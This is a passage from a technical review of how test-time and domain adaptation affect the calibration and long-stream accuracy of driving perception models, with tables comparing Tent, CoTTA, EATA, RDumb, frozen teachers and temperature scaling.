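Adaptation lowered ECE in all 12 cases, by 22% to 50%, but the adapted models were still much worse calibrated than models trained on target labels. For DAFormer, adaptation closed 58% of that gap on Cityscapes and 49% on ACDC. Bad weather remains a problem even when labels are available. The DAFormer network trained on ACDC's own labels had the same ECE, 0.126, as the network adapted from a video game to clear daytime streets.

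The negative log-likelihood also improved. For DAFormer on Cityscapes, it fell from 1.72 to 0.91, so the typical probability assigned to the true class (the geometric mean, with equal weight for each class) rose from 0.18 to 0.40. With target labels, this probability was 0.56. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, since negative log-likelihood measures accuracy as well as calibration.

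In adaptation from GTA5 to Cityscapes, the more accurate methods were also better calibrated. ECE fell and mIoU rose from DACS to DAFormer to MIC. But DACS used an older network whose source model was already worse calibrated, so comparing each adapted model with its source model gives better evidence of adaptation's effect on calibration than ranking the methods.

All these methods also train on true source labels, so the results don't show what pseudo-labels would do to calibration on their own.

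### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

Hard pseudo-labels probably cause some of the overconfidence that remains after adaptation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated teacher gives "road" a probability of 0.7 at 100 similar pixels, 70 of which show road. With soft labels, the student learns to predict 0.7. Hard labels mark all 100 pixels as "road", so the student learns a probability close to 1 even though the teacher is well calibrated.

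Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of label, without correction, by training DAFormer to adapt from GTA5 to Cityscapes:

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3% | 0.126 |
| Soft | 61.3% | 0.086 |
| Both | 68.6% | 0.105 |

Soft labels gave the lowest ECE but reduced accuracy by 7 points. This reverses the usual pattern and suggests that confidence fell even more than accuracy did. Using soft and hard labels together improved calibration over hard labels alone without reducing accuracy.

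It is less clear why accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues attribute it to poorly calibrated soft labels. They argue that perfectly calibrated soft labels would give the same expected loss as hard labels, so the drop in accuracy is evidence of miscalibration. But that equality holds if each hard label is drawn at random from the true class probabilities, whereas self-training always picks the most probable class. The soft labels may instead have been too weak a training signal, as they seem to have been in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on rotated digits.

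Averages also don't show where in an image the overconfidence remains. DA-Cal learns how much to reduce the confidence of each pixel. Its maps for ACDC show little reduction on the road but more on distant structures and partly hidden objects. In the adaptation from GTA5, it reduces confidence more along the edges of vehicles, poles and pedestrians. These maps are a trained network's estimates, not measurements against labels, but they suggest that overconfidence persists where a missed object would matter most.

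### Blending statistics for a single image

Much simpler adaptation can also improve calibration in street scenes. In *Semantic Self-adaptation*, Bahmani, Hahn and colleagues (2022) adapt a segmentation network to one image at a time and reset it after each one. They first blend the stored normalization statistics with those of the current image, giving the current image a weight of 0.1. They chose this weight using labeled images from WildDash, a collection of varied road scenes, and kept it fixed for every test.

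The experiments used ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, training both on each of the two synthetic datasets. The test images came from Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD, which shows roads in India. Each cell in the table gives the change in mIoU, then in ECE, from blending, both in percentage points.

| Source data and network | Cityscapes | BDD100K | IDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, ResNet-50 | +6.6 / −6.7 | +4.3 / −4.7 | +1.4 / −0.8 |
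| GTA5, ResNet-101 | +9.3 / −9.1 | +2.9 / −4.9 | +3.2 / −3.3 |
| SYNTHIA, ResNet-50 | +4.3 / −6.5 | +2.4 / −9.9 | +1.6 / −3.8 |
| SYNTHIA, ResNet-101 | +0.8 / −1.1 | −0.7 / −1.9 | +0.1 / −0.3 |

ECE fell in every test. For most of the networks trained on GTA5, it fell by about as much as mIoU rose. This would follow from the arithmetic above if accuracy improved while confidence stayed about the same, though only roughly, because mIoU is not the share of correct pixels. For networks trained on SYNTHIA, blending probably lowered confidence as well. In one case, ECE improved even though mIoU fell slightly.

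These results extend Nado and colleagues' findings on image classifiers to street scenes. Calibration errors were still very large after blending. Average ECE over the three test sets ranged from 26.4% to 33.5%, depending on the source data and network, so a vehicle could not treat these confidences as accurate probabilities.

Bahmani and colleagues then update the weights too:

1. They make several versions of the image at three scales, with flipping and with the color removed.
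2. They average the network's predictions over these versions and take the most probable class at each pixel as its pseudo-label.
3. For each class, they find the highest average probability anywhere in the image and ignore pixels below 0.7 times that value.
4. They train on the remaining pixels for ten steps, predict once and return to the original weights.

Because the threshold is relative, a class that the network never predicts with high confidence can still contribute pseudo-labels. With a ResNet-50 trained on GTA5, blending alone gave an average mIoU of 34.9%, and adding the weight updates raised it to 41.7%. Replacing the pseudo-label loss with entropy minimization gave 36.5%.

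Bahmani and colleagues report ECE for the blend but not for the model after these updates. Ten steps on hard labels would normally raise confidence, so the updates may undo the improvement from blending. They also describe how a confident mistake can spread if, for example, the network labels part of a road as sidewalk and the updates extend that label to similar-looking areas. Fewer than 10% of images lost accuracy, and most of those lost less than 5 points. However, adaptation took 7.9 seconds per Cityscapes image on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for the blend, so only the blend comes near the speed a vehicle needs.

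### Camera detectors

Experiments on detectors compare training losses more directly. *TeST* (Sinha, Gehler and colleagues, 2022) adapts the camera detector Faster R-CNN to four changes of conditions, using only 64 unlabeled images from each target domain. In the paper's own method, also called TeST, a teacher first learns to produce similar internal features for mildly and strongly altered versions of an image. A student then learns to match the teacher's class probabilities and boxes, with an entropy term of weight 0.25 added to its loss.

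The table compares TeST with Tent and with test-time training, which adapts a network by having it predict how an image is rotated. D-ECE is in percent. Sim10k is another set of synthetic street images.

| Change of conditions | Test-time training | Tent | TeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim10k to Cityscapes | 13.2 | 15.6 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | 10.4 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes to KITTI | 10.5 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
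| Cityscapes to BDD100K | 9.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 |

Tent had the highest calibration error (D-ECE) in all four tests. The table has no figures for the unadapted detector, so it ranks the three methods but doesn't show whether any of them improved or worsened calibration.

TeST's lower error is notable because it also minimizes entropy. A likely reason is that the teacher's soft labels limit how far the entropy term can raise confidence. For a single logit $z$ with probability $p$ and a teacher's label $q$, the combined training step is

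$$(q - p) + 0.25\, z\,p(1-p).$$

The student stops changing when this is zero. Since $z\,p(1-p)$ is at most about 0.22, the student's confidence ends no more than 0.056 above the teacher's. If the teacher gives 0.80, the student settles at about 0.855. Tent has only the entropy term, so its confidence can keep rising as long as training continues. A fixed teacher can still be overconfident, and the student will then be overconfident too.

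TeST was also more accurate than the other two methods, and higher precision lowers an overconfident detector's D-ECE. Sinha and colleagues didn't separate this effect from TeST's effect on confidence.

In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2021) tracked a detector's ECE while it adapted. Their method runs the detector ten times on each image, randomly switching off 10% of certain internal features in each run. If a box appears in at least half of the runs with the same class and an average confidence of at least 0.5, it becomes a pseudo-label. The method crops a larger region around each less certain box and uses it for adversarial training, which makes features from the source and target domains harder to tell apart.

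Expected calibration error (ECE), which here took account of box positions as well as confidence, fell during adaptation with either the selected pseudo-labels or adversarial training, and fell furthest with both. The selected pseudo-labels also became better calibrated over time.

The selection method greatly affected accuracy. In adaptation from Sim10k to Cityscapes, average precision for cars was 38.0% for the source model, 43.2% with pseudo-labels selected by ordinary confidence, 49.5% with those selected by repeated runs and 51.8% with the full method. Like the segmentation methods, this one keeps true source labels in the loss. It also starts with a round of adversarial training without pseudo-labels, because the first labels are likely to be poor. The fall in ECE is therefore evidence for carefully controlled self-training, and doesn't show how selecting pseudo-labels with a simple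 confidence threshold would affect calibration.

### Adapted image classifiers

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image classification. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated noise. Tent's calibration error rose steadily and had roughly tripled by the end. The type of noise stayed the same throughout, so changing conditions could not explain the rise. Nam and colleagues attribute it to growing overconfidence and conclude that entropy minimization systematically causes this overconfidence.

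This experiment is a good test of the mechanism, but it covers only one kind of corruption and one method. A separate test by Nam and colleagues shows why they needed constant conditions. They ran a model with fixed weights through 15 kinds of corruption, and its calibration error fluctuated considerably. ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the reliability diagrams looked very different. If they had adapted the model during that sequence, it would have been hard to tell how much of the change came from adaptation.

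Adaptation can also worsen calibration in classification when it improves accuracy. In the ImageNet tests by Tan and colleagues, EATA and CoTTA raised both accuracy and ECE. If the adapted models were overconfident throughout, the average confidence of each must have risen by about 30 points or more. CoTTA does not minimize entropy, so the problem is not limited to methods that use Tent's loss. GAIN, which has no training step that repeatedly raises confidence, improved accuracy with only a small increase in ECE.

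### Objects that belong to no known class

Calibration tests normally cover only pixels and boxes whose true class is one the model can predict. A sofa on the road belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so any class the model predicts for it is wrong, and high confidence is especially harmful. Anomaly detection tries to find such objects by scoring how unfamiliar each pixel looks.

Entropy minimization can make a model more confident about things it was never trained to recognize. Updating the normalization statistics can help, because smog or unusual lighting may otherwise make the model score even ordinary road as unfamiliar.

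Gao, Yan and He (2023) measured both effects in *ATTA* using Fishyscapes Static, a set of Cityscapes images with unfamiliar objects pasted in. They used the 30 public images and made a second version of them with random smog, color changes and blur. Average precision measures how well the anomaly score ranks pixels of unknown objects above all others. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the model flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. All figures are percentages.

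| Method | Average precision, original | Average precision, corrupted | False alarms, original | False alarms, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, an anomaly detector | 92.1 | 57.0 | 1.5 | 97.2 |
| With new statistics only | 86.5 | 82.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| With Tent | 82.4 | 81.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| With ATTA | 93.6 | 87.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Tent lowered average precision by 9.7 points on the original images but raised it by 24.4 on the corrupted ones. The new statistics produced the whole gain on the corrupted images. They also caused more than half of the loss on the original images, where the stored statistics were already suitable. Adding Tent's entropy step to the new statistics lowered average precision by 4.1 points on the original images and 0.6 on the corrupted ones.

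Adapting when nothing has changed can therefore make unknown objects harder to find, while failing to adapt in smog can make anomaly detection almost useless. ATTA tries to recognize which case applies. At each normalization layer $l$, it compares the current image's statistics with the stored ones and turns the total difference into a probability of domain shift:

$$P(\text{shift}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_l D_l + k_1}{k_2}\right),$$

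where $D_l$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ come from the variation within the training data. The probability then serves as the weight of the new statistics in the blend, so a familiar image leaves the stored statistics almost unchanged.

ATTA also adds "unknown" as an extra class to the entropy loss, so training can make the model more certain that an object is unfamiliar. ATTA trains only on pixels whose estimated probability of being unknown is below 0.3 or above 0.6, and gives the unknown class more weight because that class covers few pixels.

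Gao and colleagues selected ATTA's settings on the corrupted images in the table, so its advantage there may be somewhat inflated. They kept those settings for a separate test on 60 real photographs of animals, rocks and other obstacles on roads. Average precision rose from 45.1% to 55.8% with the selective blend and to 59.1% with the full method. Replacing the new loss with ordinary entropy over the known classes gave 54.6%, slightly worse than with no training step. At the threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels, even the full method also flagged 33.6% of ordinary ones.

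These figures measure how well the scores rank pixels, not whether the scores match true probabilities. But a lower ECE on known classes would not have revealed the loss on the original images, so an adapted driving model needs tests of both ranking and calibration.

### Starting point and training signal

The task alone does not explain why the results differ. Nado and colleagues found that new statistics improved the calibration of image classifiers, and Tan and colleagues found that SAR did the same for an older convolutional classifier. On driving images, Tent had a higher calibration error than the two other methods that Sinha and colleagues tested.

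The source model's initial calibration helps explain the results. In the segmentation tests by Li and colleagues, source models had an ECE between 18% and 44%, while the ImageNet classifiers that became worse calibrated under Tent and EATA started at 5.4% and 7.5%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues averaged over classes, but the difference is large. A model that is overconfident by 30 points can become more certain and still end up better calibrated if its accuracy improves enough, but there is far less room for this when the model starts at 5 points.

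The methods also differ in their training signal. The segmentation models and the detector that Munir and colleagues adapted had true source labels to correct them. Blending statistics uses no training loss. Tent and EATA train only on the model's own predictions and reward certainty. TeST is in between because it has no true labels but ties the student's confidence to a fixed teacher.

In these experiments, the starting point and the training signal vary together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The driving results that show an improvement over an unadapted model all come from methods that used labeled source images or changed only the normalization statistics. These results are good evidence for offline self-training and for cautious blending of normalization statistics, but they don't show that minimizing entropy or training on its own pseudo-labels, without source data, would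 make a vehicle's model better calibrated. A useful experiment would start Tent and DAFormer from the same segmentation model and record accuracy and confidence separately as they adapt.

The evidence also lacks calibration measurements for lidar detection and for long drives. The results for ST3D, ST3D++, MOS and FIND are average precision, and those for CoTTA, EATA and CoTICA on ACDC are mIoU. Whether ST3D improves calibration may depend on how much overlap a prediction needs to count as correct. Most of its gain came from tighter boxes, which make many predictions correct at a 0.7 threshold that were already correct at 0.5. If self-training also raised the confidence scores, the same detector could have become better calibrated at 0.7 and worse at 0.5.

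## Do errors accumulate over long streams?

Errors accumulate in the simplest methods, including on driving images. Several newer methods maintain their accuracy in the standard driving test, but that test is short, and methods that look stable on short streams have become less accurate than the source model on longer ones.

### Ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow

Wang and colleagues introduced the continual test-time adaptation setting and the usual test for it. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes adapts without labels to ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow in turn, and the sequence repeats ten times without resetting the model. Most researchers use SegFormer-B5, a transformer network.

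*Test-Time Training for Semantic Segmentation with Output Contrastive Loss* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives results for four of the ten rounds. The table shows mIoU in percent, first averaged over the four conditions and then for night alone.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
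| New statistics only | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Tent | 56.7 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 47.8 | 40.2 | 29.8 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 41.2 | 41.0 |
| OCL | 59.1 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |

Tent initially matches the source model, then loses about one point per round with no sign of leveling off. The loss is largest at night, where the source model was already weakest. CoTTA, which combines an averaged teacher with random restoration of source weights, stays about two points above the source model throughout. Zhang and colleagues' method, OCL, also restores weights at random. It trains the model to make matching predictions for an image and its mirror image, and pushes the predictions for different pixels apart so that they do not all drift towards one class.

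Tent's accuracy loss on this test starts near zero and grows, so it must come from weight updates that carry over from one image to the next. New normalization statistics caused most of Tent's losses in the tests by Yi and colleagues, but they would lower accuracy by the same amount in every round, because each image's statistics replace those of the image before. Maharana and colleagues attribute Tent's weakness on this test to SegFormer's layer normalization, which normalizes each input separately and stores no statistics. That may explain why Tent gains nothing at first, but not why accuracy keeps falling.

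Wang and colleagues suggest that such a decline may occur because the model learns from its own mistakes or forgets what it learned from the source data. Forgetting can happen even with correct labels. The detector that Tian and colleagues adapted with MOS on K-Radar forgot its original conditions while training on true labels. The ACDC test cannot separate the two causes because it never returns to clear Cityscapes images.

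### Newer methods and a second driving test

Many recent papers run only three rounds. In this shorter test, Lee and colleagues report 62.4% for their method CoTICA in the first round and 63.1% in the third. The method in *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) improved from 61.7% to 62.1%. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues report 62.2% for Hybrid-TTA and call it the state of the art, though their figures for older methods differ from Zhang and colleagues' by up to three points. The best methods gain about six points over the source model and show no decline in three rounds.

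Three rounds may be too few to show whether errors accumulate. Lee and colleagues also ran ten rounds on Cityscapes-C, a set of Cityscapes images with simulated brightness, fog, frost and snow. They compared CoTICA with DAT, which updates a small subset of the weights, and SVDP, which learns a pattern to add to the input image. All models in the table use SegFormer-B5, and the figures are again mIoU averaged over four conditions.

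| Method | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Tent | 53.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 45.0 |
| CoTTA | 55.6 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| DAT | 61.5 | 60.4 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| SVDP | 61.8 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| CoTICA | 60.1 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 |

CoTICA improved until the fourth round, then fell back to its first-round level. DAT lost four points and was still falling at the end. These scores are averages across conditions. In the easier conditions, DAT and SVDP were below the source model by round ten, by about three points on bright images and slightly in fog, but they were still well above it in frost and snow.

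Tent's score fell further with DeepLabV3+, an older convolutional network. It started at 54.6%, above the source model's 37.2%, but ended at 29.9%. Recomputing the normalization statistics without any training would have kept the score at about 53.5%. A developer who tested Tent for only one round would have seen a 17-point gain and no sign of the later decline.

CoTTA's stability also depends on the source model. With the model trained on GTA5, CoTTA did worse than no adaptation, and its accuracy on ACDC fell from 36.6% in the first round to 35.1% in the third.

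### Nine minutes of video

A single pass through ACDC uses 400 unlabeled images per condition, according to *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). Ten rounds through the four conditions therefore produce 16,000 predictions, but on only 1,600 distinct images. A camera at 30 frames per second records 16,000 frames in about nine minutes.

By the tenth round, the model has already trained on every image nine times. The results could therefore overstate a method's performance, because the model can become familiar with the test images, or understate it, because the same mistakes recur in every round. A car on a long drive instead records thousands of nearly identical frames, followed by images of streets that are new to the model.

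The changes in the test are also abrupt, switching from fog to night between one image and the next. Lee and colleagues tested gradual changes on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset in which day turns to night and clear weather turns to fog or rain. Average mIoU was 49.4% for the source model, 50.0% for Tent, 50.8% for CoTTA and 51.3% for CoTICA. All three adaptation methods made small gains of at most 1.9 points, but these averages do not show whether accuracy fell over time.

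### Seven and a half million images

The usual long test for image classification is a stream of 750,000 ImageNet photographs, with 15 kinds of corruption applied in turn. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that this stream ended before some methods had visibly failed, and introduced a longer test called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each CCC run contains 7.5 million images, as many as a camera would record in 69 hours at 30 frames per second.

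CCC applies two corruptions to every image. As one becomes weaker, the other becomes stronger, in steps of 0.25 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. To keep the difficulty roughly constant, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an unadapted network on every combination of corruptions and severities. They then chose paths along which its accuracy stays close to 34%, 17% or 2%. A fall in an adapted model's accuracy therefore reflects the adaptation rather than harder images.

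The table shows average accuracy in percent with a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. ETA is EATA without its penalty for moving away from the source weights.

| Method | Usual stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
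| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA nearly doubled the source model's accuracy on the usual stream but fell far below it on CCC. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty against forgetting, slightly outperformed EATA on the usual stream. On the medium version of CCC, however, ETA was almost always wrong, while EATA's accuracy did not collapse. Of the published methods that train weights, only EATA stayed above the source model at all three CCC difficulty levels. With a vision transformer, even EATA was less accurate on the medium version than the unadapted model (38.5% versus 42.0%).

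Press and colleagues also studied a small theoretical model, a batch normalization layer followed by a linear layer, trained with Tent's loss. Depending on the noise in the data, the model either adapts and stays accurate or improves at first and then collapses. The second outcome resembles the early gains and later losses in *The Entropy Enigma*. The weights keep growing in the theoretical model, and the researchers found the same growth in a real network. However, the weights became very large only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size can't be used as an early warning.

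### Resetting the weights

RDumb uses ETA's loss and returns the model to its source weights every 1,000 steps. The resets alone raised accuracy on the medium version of CCC from 1.1% to 38.9%, above every other method Press and colleagues tested. With the vision transformer, RDumb reached 50.2%.

Resetting works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On separate test corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps (12,500 images) and then declined more slowly than it had risen, so it spends most of each 1,000-step cycle near the peak. The interval made little difference once it was long enough. On held-out corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

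On the road, 200 steps with batches of 64 frames would take seven minutes. If the model updated on every frame, 200 steps would take less than seven seconds, but the frames would show nearly the same scene. Press and colleagues' results don't show how long a driving model would need to recover its gains after a reset.

A fixed interval also ignores what is happening to the model. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces it with two drift detectors. The first compares the entropy $H$ of the current prediction with its running mean $\mu$ and running standard deviation $\sigma$, and triggers a reset when

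$$\frac{|H-\mu|}{\sigma} > k.$$

The second does the same with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current class probabilities and a reference built from earlier ones. When either version detects drift, it resets the weights $\theta$ to the source weights $\theta_0$ or moves them part of the way back, with $\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\theta$.

Mishra tested the method on medium-difficulty CCC streams of one million images each. Average accuracy was 41.6% for RDumb, 44.2% with the entropy detector and full resets, and 43.8% with the divergence detector and full resets. Partial resets barely improved on RDumb. The entropy detector's advantage was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 points when they changed slowest, so it seems to help mainly by resetting soon after conditions change.

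The entropy detector could miss slow damage, because its running mean shifts along with the model's entropy. Suppose entropy falls by 0.001 per step and the mean reflects roughly the last 100 steps. The mean then lags by about 0.1. If normal variation between batches is also about 0.1, the score is at most about 1, below the best threshold of 2.5. The model could become steadily more certain for thousands of steps without triggering a reset.

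Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, tested resets on ACDC. A frozen copy of the source model computes each batch's normalization statistics, and a sharp jump from their running average triggers a reset. Because the copy is frozen, the adapted model's mistakes don't affect this signal. Over ten rounds with a small convolutional network, Tent reached 14.7% mIoU without resets, 17.0% with resets at detected changes and 17.1% with resets at known changes. Detecting these abrupt changes therefore worked almost as well as knowing when they occurred. The paper gives no result for the unadapted network, so it is unclear whether Tent with resets was better than no adaptation.

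### Why an averaged teacher only delays the problem

CoTTA and many later methods rely on a mean teacher to keep errors from building up. Sójka, Masana and colleagues examine that assumption in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. Let $\theta_n$ be the student's weights after $n$ steps, $\theta'_n$ the teacher's and $\beta$ the smoothing factor. Expanding the teacher's running average step by step, back to the source weights $\theta_0$, gives

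$$\theta'_n = \beta^n\theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta_i .$$

After $n$ steps, the source weights directly contribute a share of $\beta^n$ to the teacher's weights. At the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, this share is 37% after 1,000 steps, 5% after 3,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000. A car that updates its model 30 times a second would reach 10,000 steps in under six minutes. After that, practically nothing in the formula keeps the teacher close to the source model.

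A vanishing share does not by itself make the teacher worse, because the student also started from the source weights. If $u_i$ is the student's total change after $i$ steps, then $\theta_i=\theta_0+u_i$. The coefficients in the sum and $\beta^n$ add up to 1, so

$$\theta'_n = \theta_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,u_i .$$

The teacher is thus the source model plus a weighted average of the student's changes. Random errors in different directions largely cancel in this average. But if wrong labels push the student by the same small amount $e$ at every step, then $u_i = i\,e$. After many steps the teacher has moved by about $(n-999)\,e$, so it drifts as far as the student did, about 1,000 steps later. Its labels then get worse, which adds to the student's errors.

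Sójka and colleagues propose setting $\beta$ to 1, which freezes the teacher's weights. The student, which makes the final predictions, still learns by matching the teacher's predictions across different versions of an image. Some of the teacher's labels are wrong, but the student's mistakes cannot make them worse.

### Frozen and averaged teachers on long streams

Sójka and colleagues removed every other safeguard, including CoTTA's random restoration, to isolate the teacher's effect. They tried CoTTA's consistency loss and a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of two versions of the same image and separates those of different images. The figures are percent accuracy, first for one pass through ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, then averaged over 20 passes, and finally on CCC.

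| Loss | Teacher | One pass | 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | averaged | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | averaged | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The two kinds of teacher are almost equally accurate over one pass. With the averaged teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass, which a standard benchmark would not have shown.

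The frozen teacher prevented the collapse, but the student may have learned very little from the consistency loss. In the main experiments with batches of 64, updating the normalization statistics without any training gave 31.4% over 20 passes and 27.3% on CCC, the same as the frozen teacher with the consistency loss. With the contrastive loss, the student did learn something beyond the updated statistics.

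Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four complete methods, including CoTTA, and ran each on five long streams with two batch sizes. With averaged teachers, accuracy ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 tests. With frozen teachers, this happened in three tests, all with the smaller batches. The share of images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model misclassified stayed constant with frozen teachers but rose in most tests with averaged ones.

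The driving experiment used CarlaTTA, a set of simulated street scenes from *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022). A segmentation network trained on clear daytime scenes processed a gradual change from day to night 20 times. Without adaptation, the network reached 58.4% mIoU. The table gives CoTTA's average with each kind of teacher at five learning rates, including the default of 0.00025.

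| Learning rate | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.0025 | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.00025 | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.000025 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.0000025 | 61.5 | 61.7 |

At the default rate, CoTTA lost 7.5 points with an averaged teacher and gained 2.4 with a frozen one. Its results on ACDC were flat, but there it ran on a different network for half as many rounds. In the present test, it also used one altered version of each image to make its labels instead of averaging over 32.

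Both columns improve as the learning rate falls, and the best results come from models that barely train. Most of the three-point gain probably comes from new normalization statistics, as it did for the consistency loss on photographs. In this test, freezing the teacher made training much less harmful, but there is little sign that training helped.

### The cost of resets and frozen teachers

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that a full reset erases knowledge that may be useful later, and that a fixed schedule triggers resets regardless of the actual risk of collapse. They propose resetting only part of the network, and only when that risk is high. Sójka and colleagues add that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which could happen at a dangerous moment for a car in fog. Still, right after a reset the car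 is running the source model, which the developer has tested, so it is no worse off than if it had never adapted.

A frozen teacher limits how far the student can move from the source model, which can greatly reduce accuracy when a method would otherwise work well. Over 20 passes through the corrupted ImageNet photographs, complete CoTTA averaged 52.8% accuracy with its usual teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA with its usual teacher would eventually collapse too, because the number of newly misclassified images kept rising. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, CoTTA with $\beta$ at 0.9999 did better than the frozen-teacher version over 20 passes but worse when they extended the stream to 100.

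A compromise is to let the teacher learn during the first pass and then freeze it. This raised CoTTA's result on the ImageNet stream from 35.4% to 45.0% but lowered it on another dataset from 56.0% to 49.1%. The right moment to freeze the teacher depends on the data, and a vehicle doesn't have the labels needed to find it.

Whether RDumb or a frozen teacher worked better depended on batch size. With batches of 64, RDumb averaged 53.3% accuracy over the five long streams, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a frozen teacher. With batches of ten, RDumb averaged 46.2% and the same frozen-teacher method 48.8%. Driving is closer to the small-batch setting, and its consecutive frames are similar. When Sójka and colleagues sorted images to put similar classes next to one another, methods with frozen teachers lost accuracy but were still more accurate than their original versions.

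The longest streams all consist of photographs with synthetic corruptions, which *AR TTA* (2023) describes as the typical material for testing test-time adaptation. Besides degrading the image, real fog changes how people drive and which objects are in view. The collapses on CCC therefore show that a method can fail after looking stable, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many hours of driving that would take. The driving tests lend some support to this concern, since Tent's performance declined on both ACDC and Cityscapes-C and CoTTA's declined in simulation.

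### Accuracy and calibration over time

Researchers often describe error accumulation as a calibration problem. Wang and colleagues say that pseudo-labels become noisier and miscalibrated as conditions change, and Niloy and colleagues attribute the gradual build-up of errors to miscalibrated labels. But Zhang, Lee, Press, Mishra, Niloy, Sójka and their colleagues report their long-stream results as accuracy, error rates or mIoU, not ECE.

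"Collapse" in these studies therefore means that accuracy has fallen below the source model's. A model can avoid collapse and still become badly calibrated, as CoTTA did in the ImageNet tests by Tan and colleagues. CoTTA's steady 58.6% on ACDC would be the same whether its average confidence had stayed at 0.80 or risen to 0.95.

Tent's calibration probably worsened as its accuracy fell on ACDC, because its loss rewards confidence. In image classification, Nam and colleagues measured a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) with Tent, while GAIN, which leaves the network's weights frozen, kept ECE nearly steady on a long stream.

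Resets and frozen teachers may limit overconfidence as well as errors. A reset restores the source model's confidence, and a student that learns from a frozen teacher's probabilities has a fixed target. Both methods rely on a source model that is often overconfident in fog or at night, so calibration could be stable but poor. Researchers already have the labels for ACDC, so they would only need to record ECE in each round to check this.

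## Can confidence be checked and corrected without target labels?

A vehicle that adapts to new conditions has no labels for them, so it cannot measure its calibration error or fit the standard correction.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks. It divides all logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

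$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more peaked. At $T=2$, a pixel's probabilities of 0.7 for road, 0.2 for sidewalk and 0.1 for terrain become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The developer picks the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labeled examples that the model did not train on.

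The examples used to set the temperature have to come from the conditions of use. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *PseudoCal* that correct predictions lower the best temperature and wrong ones raise it. The best temperature therefore depends on the share of wrong predictions, which changes with the weather or sensor.

Adaptation also changes the best temperature. In the earlier example, 100 candidate objects all had a logit of 1, and 60 of them were pedestrians. A temperature of 2.5 lowers the confidence from 0.73 to 0.60, which matches the accuracy. After ten training steps on hard pseudo-labels, the logits are about 2.5 and the best temperature is 6.1. The old temperature now gives a confidence of 0.73, so the detector is again overconfident by 0.13, although neither the weather nor any prediction has changed.
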